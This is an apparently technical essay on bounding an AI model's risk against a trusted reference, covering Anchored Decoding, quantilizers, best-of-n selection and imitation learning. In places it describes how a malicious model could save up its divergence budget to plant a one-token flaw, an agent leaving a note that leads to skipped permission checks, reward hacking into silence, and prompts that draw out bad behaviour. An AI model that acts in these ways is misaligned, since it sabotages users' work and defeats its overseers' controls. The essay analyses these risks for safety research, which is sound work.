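where k_t is the allowance for token number t. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a weight λ. Minimising KL(q‖m) + λ · KL(q‖p) gives a weighted geometric mean of the two models,

q(y) ∝ m(y)^w · p(y)^(1−w), with w = 1/(1 + λ).

If the capable model already fits within the allowance, w is 1 and the method uses that model unchanged. If the allowance is zero, w is 0 and the method uses only the safe model for that token. Otherwise, a quick numerical search finds the w that uses the allowance exactly.

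Suppose the capable model has memorised a passage and gives its next word a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 1%. Treat all other words as a single option. With an allowance of 2.2 bits, the geometric mean gives the memorised word 47%. If the next 19 words have the same probabilities and each gets the same allowance, the chance of producing all 20 memorised words falls from 82% under the capable model to about one in three million. Long copying is hard under such a limit because the memorised word has to be chosen at every step.

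A fixed allowance would be wasteful, since the two models agree closely on most tokens. The method therefore banks what it doesn't spend. With a base rate of k per token, the allowance for token t is

k_t = t · k − (divergence spent so far) − (prefix debt),

or zero if this is negative. At k = 2.2 bits, ten easy tokens that cost 0.3 bits each leave about 21 bits for the eleventh.

The prefix debt makes the method more cautious after suspicious prompts. For every token in the prompt, the program computes the log-ratio of the capable model's probability to the safe model's. It averages the five largest log-ratios, counting negative ones as zero, and subtracts the result from the account before generation starts. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt. With a debt of 13 bits and k = 2.2 bits, the safe model generates roughly the first six tokens alone. He and colleagues added this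 feature after finding that copying tends to begin early in a continuation.

The guarantee for the whole text follows from the chain rule. The method never exceeds its accumulated budget, so the per-token divergences along any text of at most T tokens add up to no more than K = T · k. KL(q‖p) is the average of this sum over texts drawn from q, so it is also at most K for every prompt. The prefix debt only lowers the total. Solving the problem one token at a time may miss the best distribution over whole texts, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee.

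### How well does it prevent copying?

He et al. combined three capable models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two safe ones (TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B), giving six pairs. Only one pair shares a token vocabulary, so the other five used a byte-level version of the method. They had the models continue excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and used six measures of overlap to compare the results with the originals. The "copying gap" is the difference between the capable model's score and the safe model's.

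These are the results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, with texts of up to 200 tokens. The paper states k in natural units, and the second column converts the total budget to bits. Factual precision is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

| Setting | Total budget | Copying gap closed | Factual precision | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 bits | 100% | 9% | 3.02 |
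| k = 0.1 | 29 bits | about 100% | 10% | 3.14 |
| k = 1.5 | 433 bits | over 99% | 48% | 3.86 |
| k = 5 | 1,443 bits | about 80% | 53% | 4.02 |
| Capable model alone | no limit | 0% | 52% | 4.04 |

The paper's headline claim is that Anchored Decoding closes "up to 75%" of the gap. This is an understatement, because 75% is the threshold the researchers set for high protection, and the result at k = 1.5 is far above it. Among the methods that reached the threshold, Anchored Decoding had the best factual precision and fluency for all six pairs.

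For this pair, generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the capable model alone, because the safe model is much smaller. The byte-level version took 1.5 times as long, and the prefix debt increased the wait for the first byte from 0.19 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

The method cannot distinguish memorised prose from rare knowledge, because in both cases the capable model assigns the text high probability and the safe one doesn't. As k rose, factual precision recovered quickly in biographies of well-known people and more slowly in those of obscure ones.

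He and colleagues also derived a version that limits max-divergence. With k_t in bits, its solution for each token is

q(y) = min(c · m(y), 2^(k_t) · p(y)),

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the clipped distribution from the rejection loop, applied to one token and tuned so that β/Z equals 2^(k_t). The allowances add up along every text, so the whole text satisfies a ratio bound with R = 2^K. In their tests, this version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual precision. They kept KL divergence for the main method because copyright cases turn on substantial similarity between works, not on the appearance of a single high-probability token.

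### What does the KL budget promise about a rare flaw?

At the budgets in the table, it guarantees almost nothing. By the KL event bound, a budget of 433 bits allows every text to contain a flaw that the safe model produces once in a billion texts, or even about once in 10¹³⁰. Even k = 0.1, which leaves the output little better than the safe model's, allows the one-in-a-billion flaw in 97% of texts.

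The max-divergence version is only a modest improvement at these settings. At k = 0.1, it limits the flaw to 49%, and at k = 1.5 it gives no limit either. Reducing R to 8 over 200 tokens would require an allowance of 0.015 bits per token, about a tenth of the smallest one tested.

The choice of measure matters much more for long copied passages. Suppose the safe model gives a 200-token passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With a bound of 433 bits, the KL guarantee allows the method to reproduce the passage 43% of the time, while the max-divergence guarantee limits the probability to 2⁻⁵⁶⁷. The KL theorem therefore doesn't explain why the experiments found almost no copying at k = 1.5.

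The results may not be as good against sabotage, because a planted flaw may need only one token, whereas copying a passage requires getting every word right. Making a one-in-a-billion token certain uses 29.9 bits of the budget. At k = 1.5, which is 2.2 bits per token, that much can accumulate by the fourteenth token if the first thirteen use none of it and there is no prefix debt. A malicious model could therefore imitate the safe one for a line or two and then use all the accumulated budget on the flaw.

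In the paper's own test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the safe model solved 1.8%, the capable model 50.6%, and Anchored Decoding at k = 1.5 solved 48.8%. A budget that allows so many correct programs that the safe model couldn't write can also allow flawed ones.

### Agents

An agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, often hundreds of times in one task. Its actions change its later inputs, so a bound on each action relative to the reference can fail to limit harm that the agent set up with earlier actions.

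Suppose an agent can leave a note in a project's files saying that permission checks are unnecessary. The reference writes such a note in one task out of 10,000 and, after reading it, skips the checks half the time, so the baseline risk is one in 20,000. An agent with R = 8 per action is allowed to write the note in 8 tasks out of 10,000 and then skip the checks every time, which makes the risk one in 1,250. That is 16 times the baseline, although both actions stay within their limits. The second action looks ordinary on its own, because the reference also skips the checks half the time after reading the note.

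The bound therefore has to cover the trajectory, the entire sequence of actions and results. As in a conversation, the ratio for the trajectory is the product of the ratios for the actions, because the computer's responses follow the same rules whichever model is acting and their probabilities cancel. If the ratio for each action can be as high as 1.1, the ratio for 100 actions can reach about 13,800. If files or notes carry over into the next session, the trajectory continues there too.

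The budget method in the max-divergence version of Anchored Decoding would also work here, because its proof holds for any history. A developer could set a budget of 3 bits for a whole task, subtract the largest possible log-ratio at each action, and switch to the reference once the budget is used up. The bound would then be relative to the risk of letting the reference do the whole task.

Abstentions also accumulate when consensus sampling is used for long tasks. If it abstains on 5% of actions and each abstention stops the work, an agent finishes only 0.6% of 100-action tasks. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question.

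## How useful can a model be within a ratio bound?

A ratio bound limits good outputs in the same way as harmful ones. If G is a set of valuable outputs, such as the correct solutions to a problem, then

q(G) ≤ R · p(G).

Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a million tries. With R = 8, the deployed model solves it at most 8 times in a million, however capable the models behind it are. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems used to test Anchored Decoding, the safe model solved 1.8%. A bound of R = 8 on every problem would have capped the average at 14.4%, and matching the capable model's 50.6% would have required an R of at least 28.

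The cap matters less for tasks that the reference sometimes gets right. If the reference succeeds 10% of the time, R = 8 allows success 80% of the time and R = 10 allows it every time. Reliable success requires R to be at least 1/p(G), and at that value the limit on the probability of harm is p(U)/p(G). If p(U) is one in a billion, this limit is one in 100 million for a task that the reference solves 10% of the time, and one in a thousand for a task that it solves once in a million tries. The reference therefore needs to succeed often enough at the task, as well as being harmless. A program that types random letters would be a poor reference for coding because it almost never produces working code, even though it almost never plants a security flaw.

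### Quantilizers

For a fixed R, a developer has to decide which outputs should become more likely. Jessica Taylor worked out the best choice in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper about agents whose utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) leaves out some of what their operators care about. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by estimated utility, then draws at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative frequencies under the reference. The reference could be the distribution of actions a person would take.

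*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states that the expected cost of a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference when f = 0.1, and at most 100 times when f = 0.01. "Cost" means any harm that the utility function misses, and the bound holds even if nobody knows what that harm is. The proof also shows why no other rule does better.

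1. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of p(a)/f and every other action zero. (An action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left, which is less than p(a)/f.) This is a ratio bound with R = 1/f.
2. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the ratio bound by c(a) and adding up gives an expected cost of at most 1/f times the reference's.
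3. Now take any other rule that keeps expected cost within this limit for every possible cost function. One possible cost function charges for a single action a and nothing else. So the rule can't give a more than p(a)/f.
4. Every permitted rule therefore has the same ceilings. The way to get the most expected utility is to fill the ceilings starting from the best action, which is what the quantilizer does.

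In the earlier example of a bug in the reward formula, the best policy for R = 8 was a quantilizer with f = 1/8.

### An example with backups

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its computing bill, and the reference is what the company's own engineers would do. The amounts are in thousands of dollars. The agent knows the savings but not the damage.

| Action | Reference | Estimated saving | Damage |
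|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Resize the servers | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| Redesign the storage | 9.99% | 30 | 0 |
| Delete the backups | 0.01% | 50 | 10,000 |

Here is how different rules do on average.

| Rule | Chance of deleting the backups | Saving | Damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 7.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.5 | 0.02% | 14.0 | 2 | 12.0 |
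| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 0.1% | 30.0 | 10 | 20.0 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.01 | 1% | 30.2 | 100 | −69.8 |
| Highest saving within δ = 0.01 | 1.01% | 7.5 | 101 | −93.5 |
| Highest saving, no limit | 100% | 50.0 | 10,000 | −9,950 |

The quantilizer with f = 0.1 more than triples the net benefit. Lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 adds almost nothing to the saving but multiplies the damage by ten. The company can find the best f without knowing which action is dangerous. It only needs an upper limit d on the average damage its engineers do, because the quantilizer's net result is at least its average saving minus d/f. With d = 1, this formula gives exactly the quantilizers' figures in the last column, because the only damaging action also has the highest estimated saving.

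The total variation row shows the opposite trade. A bound of δ = 0.01 leaves at least 99% of the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the agent still leaves everything alone nearly half the time and the average saving rises by only 7%, but the damage rises a hundredfold. The quantilizer with f = 0.1 is at a total variation distance of 0.9 from the reference, and most of that distance comes from the changes that increase the saving.

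For very rare successes, though, total variation allows more. If the reference solves a problem once in a million tries, δ = 0.01 permits a success rate of 1%, while R = 8 permits only 8 in a million. If the reference succeeds 10% of the time, δ = 0.01 permits only 11%, while R = 8 permits 80%. The two bounds permit the same success rate when the reference's rate is δ/(R − 1), as they did for harm.

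### Best-of-n

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For language models this now seems too pessimistic. The method of Sriraman and Block, which returns a random one of the k best-scoring answers out of n, comes close to a quantilizer. On average, the n draws contain n · p(y) copies of any given answer y, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being the one returned. So

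q(y) ≤ (n/k) · p(y).

With k = 1 this is best-of-n sampling, and the factor is n. The proof makes no assumption about the scores, so the bound holds even if a malicious model assigns them. An untrusted model can therefore judge a trusted model's drafts. With eight drafts, it can't make any answer more than eight times as likely as it is under the trusted model.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F − p(y))ⁿ, where p(y) is the chance that a single random draw returns y and F is the chance that it scores no higher than y. The highest-scoring answer has F = 1. If that answer is rare, best-of-n returns it with probability close to n · p(y), so the ratio is close to n. If it is common, the ratio is smaller,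 because no probability can exceed 1. With two equally likely answers, for example, the ratio never exceeds 2 for any n.

Beirami and colleagues also show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n in natural units, is only an upper limit. For n = 8 it comes to 1.74 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of 2.09 bits for the order-2 Rényi divergence, and the max-divergence is at most 3 bits. The max-divergence limit gives the best protection, even though it is the largest of the three. If a flaw appears in one in a billion answers from the reference distribution, a KL divergence of 1.74 bits would by itself allow it in about 7% of the model's answers, while knowing that the answers came from best-of-8 limits it to 8 in a billion.

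For the same factor, best-of-n beats a random draw from the reference less often than a quantilizer does. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for n = 8. Choosing at random among the ten best of 80 draws has the same factor and wins about 93% of the time if there are no ties, but it takes ten times as many draws.

### Selection pressure in bits

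As with the filters discussed earlier, drawing from the reference until an output passes a check V gives a factor of 1/p(V), where p(V) is the chance that a reference output passes. The logarithm of the factor measures the selection pressure in bits, which is log n for best-of-n, log(1/f) for a quantilizer, and log(1/p(V)) for a check. Halving the fraction of outputs that survive adds one bit, and the bits from successive stages add up.

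The usable ratio bound depends on the gap between the baseline risk and the risk the developer tolerates. If the baseline is one in a billion and the developer tolerates one in a million, the bound can be as large as 1,000, or about 10 bits.

| Selection | Draws needed | Bits | Limit on a one-in-a-billion flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 in a billion |
| Check that one output in 1,000 passes | 1,000 on average | 10 | 1 in a million |
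| The same check, then best of 8 | 8,000 on average | 13 | 8 in a million |
| Best of 8 at each of ten steps | 80 short pieces | 30 | none |

When selecting among whole answers, each extra bit doubles the number of draws, and better algorithms can't generally avoid this. Sriraman and Block prove that there are cases where matching a policy with a ratio of M takes roughly M draws, even with a perfect scorer. Using up 30 bits would take about a billion answers, so the computation needed is a kind of safeguard. Selecting step by step removes that safeguard, because the factors multiply across steps. The method in the last row of the table generates no more text than the one in the first, but its factor is about a billion. Developers have good reasons to select this way. According to Beirami and colleagues, choosing the best block at each stage generally gives a similar trade-off between reward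 and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller.

A strong check on a weak model can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose a small, safe model writes a working version of some difficult program once in a billion tries, and half of these working versions contain a security hole that the tests don't detect. The baseline risk is one in two billion, but half of the programs that pass the tests have the hole. At such pass rates, the safety of the result depends almost entirely on the tests. The example is plausible because a model that finds a working program mostly by luck will find short ones more often, and leaving out the security checks makes a program shorter.

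The bound gives the worst-case risk. The actual risk is the share of outputs passing the check that are harmful. If a flaw doesn't affect an output's chance of passing, that share stays at the baseline risk, however strict the check is. If the check also catches most flaws, the share is lower. The number of bits matters because nobody can measure this share for hidden sabotage.

A stronger reference needs less selection. One that solves the task once in ten tries needs 6.6 fewer bits of selection than one that solves it once in a thousand. But a stronger reference may also be harder to trust, so a developer who wants both usefulness and a small factor has to weigh the reference's strength against that risk.

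### Errors in the score

The ratio bound also limits how much less accurate a scorer can become after selection. Let e be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the reference's outputs. Under a ratio bound of n, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of n, so the root-mean-square error on the returned answers is at most √n · e. If scores run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1 for n = 10,000. An error of 1 is as large as the full range of scores, so the scores may be meaningless at n = 10,000.

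Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n can lose about this much in the worst case. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the scores kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which more selection distorts the output without improving it.

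Huang and colleagues also show how a poor reference limits every method that works from its samples and an imperfect scorer. Let C be the average, over a better policy's outputs, of the probability that policy gives an output divided by the probability the reference gives it. For any such method, however much computation it uses, there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least ¼ · √C · e, where e is the scorer's error. With e = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.025 at C = 100 and at least 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale, at C = 10,000.

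A reference that is too predictable also leaves the model little to select from. If the reference gives one answer 99% of the time, R = 8 lets the model give all other answers combined at most 8% of the time, so it still gives the usual answer at least 92% of the time. Good imitations of human experts may well be this predictable on routine questions.

### What if the best-looking actions are the harmful ones?

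In the example with the backups, the top tenth of the reference's actions contained all of its harmful ones. Actions that do unrecorded damage often score well because the score leaves out the damage. The guarantee still holds, because the factor 1/f already allows for all the harmful actions being in the top fraction f. But if every high-scoring action does damage, no value of f makes the model useful, because its results are mediocre when f is large and harmful when f is small.

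Another worry is that an agent told to settle for "good enough" might build a second agent that maximises, since that is a very effective way to get a good result. MIRI points out that a quantilizer has some protection against this, because if people almost never delegate their work to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on their behaviour almost never does so either.

Unrecorded benefits cause more trouble. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the part that the score records and a hidden part, and assumes that the reference's hidden part averages at least −d. If the hidden part can never be positive, the quantilizer has the best guarantee, as Taylor proved. Suppose instead that it can be as high as b. The guaranteed hidden loss then grows from d/f to

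d/f + b · (1 − f)/f.

With d = 1, b = 1,000 and f = 0.1, the loss can reach 9,010 instead of 10. This happens if the bottom 90% of the engineers' actions each bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the top 10% each do hidden damage of 9,010. The engineers' average is −1, which looks harmless, but a quantilizer keeps only the damaging 10%.

Carey also shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad it can be, then either imitating the reference or maximising the score has the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Taylor's paper had already noted a version of this problem for settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. So quantilizers suit narrow tasks whose side effects are mostly negative, such as cutting a computing bill, but are less suited to open-ended work,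 where much of what people achieve may never appear in the score.

### One decision or many

A quantilizer that makes each decision separately can exceed its factor over several decisions, because the factors multiply, as they did for the ten modules with a shared backdoor. Suppose an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The reference picks uniformly, so its total score averages 1. A quantilizer with f = 1/8 in each game always names numbers above 0.875, and its total averages 1.875. If the damage occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, it is 64 times as likely as under the reference. A quantilizer that instead ranks pairs of numbers by their total and draws from the top eighth keeps the factor at 8. Its total averages 1.67, so its improvement over the reference is about a quarter smaller.

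Ranking entire sequences of actions soon becomes impractical. If the damage is a sum of separate amounts, one for each visit to a bad situation, it is enough to limit how often the agent gets into each situation, compared with the reference. In the worst case, all the damage occurs in the situation whose frequency has risen by the largest factor, so a policy's guaranteed result is its average reward minus d times that factor, where d is the reference's average damage. If later rewards are discounted by a fixed percentage per step, the best policy doesn't need to remember the past, and linear programming can find it in time polynomial in the number of situations. This policy is generally no longer a simple draw from the top fraction, because an agent can't freely choose how often it ends up in each situation.

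This method covers combined harms only if the description of a situation includes what the agent did earlier. For the agent that left a note about permission checks, the description would have to include the contents of the project's files. The number of possible situations is then so large that even a running time polynomial in that number is impractical.

One can try to train the policy instead of computing it. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* suggests maximising the average score minus the largest log-ratio in a batch of samples. This pushes the model towards behaving like a quantilizer, but a batch usually misses the rare outputs for which the ratio matters most.

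### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car stuck in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game where a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human recordings.

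Agents trained to maximise the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with f = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

The number of recordings may explain part of this. The top 1% contained about 38 of the 3,835 recordings for the hopping robot, but only about four of the 380 for pinball. A network trained on four games approximates the top 1% poorly, and the ratio bound applies to the exact quantilizer, not to a network trained to approximate it. Drawing answers from a language model and selecting among them avoids this problem, because the selected answers come from the reference itself.

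## What if the reference is not as safe as assumed?

Every limit of the form R · p(U) depends on the baseline risk p(U). But the reference p is usually a trained model too, and it only approximates the distribution t that its developers really trust, such as the habits of a group of careful programmers. The error in that approximation carries over to the deployed model.

If p is within total variation distance δ of t, then p(U) ≤ t(U) + δ, so

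q(U) ≤ R · p(U) ≤ R · t(U) + R · δ.

The ratio factor R multiplies the reference's error δ as well as the programmers' risk. Suppose the programmers would plant a flaw in one program in a billion, δ is 0.001 and R is 8. The limit on the deployed model's risk is then 0.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the error. The model reaches this limit if the reference's error consists entirely of flawed programs and the model makes each of them eight times as likely.

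If p instead satisfies a ratio bound relative to t with factor R′, the two factors multiply:

q(U) ≤ R · R′ · t(U).

With R′ = 3, the limit is 24 in a billion. The table also includes two KL bounds, which differ only in the order of the two distributions.

| How p stays close to t | Highest p(U) | Highest q(U) with R = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound, R′ = 3 | 3 in a billion | 24 in a billion |
| Total variation, δ = 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
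| KL(p‖t) of 0.01 bits | 0.057% | 0.46% |
| KL(t‖p) of 0.01 bits | 0.69% | 5.5% |

Unfortunately, the last row describes how developers normally train an imitator.

### Training works in the wrong direction

An imitator learns from examples drawn from t. Its standard training loss is its average −log p(y) on those examples, and minimising this loss is the same as minimising KL(t‖p). The loss is high if p gives a low probability to something the trusted source does. It barely rises if p gives some probability to outputs the trusted source never produces, because those outputs don't appear among the examples. If p imitates t in 99 answers out of 100 and inserts a flaw in the other, the loss rises by log(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits per answer. Nobody would notice this increase, because the loss on a long answer can easily exceed 100 bits.

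*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al.) gives a minimal example in which a trusted policy t never takes some action, while its imitator p and the deployed agent both take it 0.5% of the time. The agent matches its reference p exactly, and KL(t‖p) is only 0.007 bits. But the KL divergence of the agent from t is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that t never takes.

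More training data helps slowly. Suppose an observer has watched n decisions without seeing a particular action, and started with no opinion about how common it was. Laplace's rule of succession then estimates the action's probability as 1/(n + 2). After a million decisions, the estimate is about one in a million, which is a thousand times too high if the true probability is one in a billion.

### The open-minded imitator

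The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator. It gives every computable model of the demonstrator a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the model's shortest program, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the demonstrator. It then predicts using the weighted average of the models' predictions. Because shorter programs get more weight, the imitator favours simple explanations.

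An agent then maximises reward while staying close to this imitator in KL divergence. The theorem states that once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with almost the highest possible reward and only a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if the human demonstrators would never have behaved that way. The proof constructs the policy's probability from the imitator's uncertainty.

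1. Take any model of the demonstrator. Write a second model that behaves identically until E happens and pursues maximum reward afterwards.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to describe E, the reward and a search for good actions, plus one number that sets how close to the optimum the search must get.
3. The second model's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change that ratio.
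4. When E happens, the imitator gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability to maximising reward. An agent can switch to that behaviour at a cost of at most Δ bits for the rest of its life.

More training data only makes new events harder to describe, because the simple ones have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the situation to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

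A 2024 experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without further fine-tuning, as both the reference and the environment. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. In earlier attempts, a fixed penalty per token had failed because the agent ignored it once it found a rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore built in a hard limit on the agent's divergence from the reference of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

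The agents learned to say nothing because mutual silence reliably earned half the maximum reward, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then assigned high probability to the pattern continuing, so each further silence used almost none of the budget. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

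Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent in reply to remarks like the student's in even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from real people than its budget suggests. The experiment confirms that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, but not that high reward and simplicity generally go together, since silence is simple for other reasons.

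Later work on fine-tuning has mostly aimed to improve performance. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the penalty wherever the original model's next-token prediction is uncertain, which worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. The theorem supports the opposite approach, because an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores where it might be wrong. Policies trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, and ended up far from the reference. This method deals with errors in the reward, but it doesn't limit harms that the reward model can't recognise. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the KL penalty as an obstacle when a model has to move far from its starting point, but warns that training without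 any constraint often ends in meaningless text.

### Does a ratio bound escape the theorem?

A ratio bound helps only partly. Step 4 holds for each sequence of actions separately, so the reward-maximising policy makes no sequence more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. Any ratio bound with R of 2^Δ or more therefore permits the policy in full.

Below that value, a ratio bound is far stricter than a KL budget of the same size. Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the imitator gives the unwanted behaviour a probability of exactly 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With R = 8, the agent can adopt that behaviour with a probability of at most 8 in a million. A KL budget of log₂ 8 = 3 bits allows a probability of 18%.

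Any program of more than a few dozen characters takes hundreds of bits, so R = 8 may leave a negligible risk for the idealised imitator, but the budgets of 433 bits or more that Anchored Decoding used against copying may not. Real models can give odd behaviour more probability than this estimate suggests, since 29 bits were enough to produce silence in the experiment. A small R also doesn't correct errors in the reference, so if the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to something the demonstrators would never do, the bound still starts from one in a million.

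### Underestimate, then ask

The remedy is to build a reference that errs in the safe direction. The imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which takes the lowest probability among its plausible models of the demonstrator and otherwise defers to the human, is such a reference. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this reference never exceeds t, so R′ = 1 and

q(y) ≤ R · p(y) ≤ R · t(y).

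For this reason, Cohen and colleagues proposed it as the reference for KL-constrained agents. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

A cut-off, c, determines which models count as plausible. The program ranks the models by their current weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the program never drops the true model is at least 1 − c/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. Lowering c strengthens this guarantee but makes the program ask for help more often.

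They illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of the agent's taste. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, each with about 12,000 recommendations to make, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. With c set at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about 5 in a billion. That chance acts like the additive δ in an (ε, δ) bound, so it would need to be smaller still to give a useful bound on a one-in-a-billion harm.

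The proven limit on requests is much looser than this performance. It applies to the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking:

expected sum ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / c³.

The sum is finite, so requests must eventually become rare. But in the travel example the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit requests over 32,768 steps.

The limit on bad events has a similar problem. Leaving out a constant and a smaller correction, an event with probability b under the human has a probability of at most

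A / (ln(A/b))³

with the imitator in charge, provided the true model stays on the list. A is the number above multiplied by the square of the number of time steps. As b falls towards zero, so does the limit, which no earlier work had shown for a setting that never restarts. But it falls only with the cube of a logarithm. In the travel example the limit is above 1 unless b has more than ten billion billion zeros after the decimal point.

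The limit is this weak, even though the imitator underestimates the probability of every action, because the imitator sometimes asks the human for help. If it asks with probability θ, an action can occur because the imitator chose it or because the human did, and its total probability can reach (1 + θ) times the human's own. These factors multiply over a long run. A sequence that the imitator carries out entirely by itself is never more likely than under the human, so a developer who replaces asking with abstention keeps the exact ratio bound.

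The model then abstains more often. If the underestimated probabilities for a prompt add up to 0.3, a model with R = 2 can answer at most 60% of the time. Abstention increases with longer texts, as it does when consensus sampling combines several uncertain references. No one knows how to compute this imitator at the scale of a language model. A handful of separately trained models could stand in for the full list, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the handful covers every important possibility. The true demonstrator must also be on the list, but no program describes a person exactly.

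### One prompt, another baseline

Even a perfect imitation of t has a baseline risk that changes with the prompt. Angell and colleagues measured this change by having another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that were not designed to trick a model. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewording, which is 300 million times higher. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. If Phi-4 were the reference and R were 8, the limit for the first request would rise from 40 in a trillion to 1.2%. The worst rewording of the second request would have no meaningful limit, because 8 times 19% is more than 100%.

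Deliberate attacks can do more than innocent rewording. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) try to prove that safety training cannot withstand such attacks unless it removes the bad behavior completely. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved distribution and a badly behaved one, where the bad one has a small weight w. Conditioning on a prompt updates the weights, so an attacker fills the prompt with sentences that are more likely under the bad distribution than under the good one.

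Suppose each such sentence gives b nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds of the bad writer by about e^b. With w at one in a billion and b = 5, five sentences raise the odds from a billion to one against to roughly 70 to one in favour. In general, the theorem guarantees an effective prompt with a length, in sentences, of

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/η) + ln 4) / b,

where η is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad writer's. For η = 0.01, this is six sentences if b = 5 and two if b = 20, the ends of the range that Wolf and colleagues consider realistic. Choosing the best of n answers barely helps, because it only adds ln(n)/b sentences.

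They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023, by prompting it with sentences from a version fine-tuned to be disagreeable. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, as the estimated values of w and b predicted, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that b was about five times higher in the chat model than in the model before safety training. They conjecture that such training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. The fine-tuned version was only a stand-in for the bad writer, because nobody can extract the actual component from a model.

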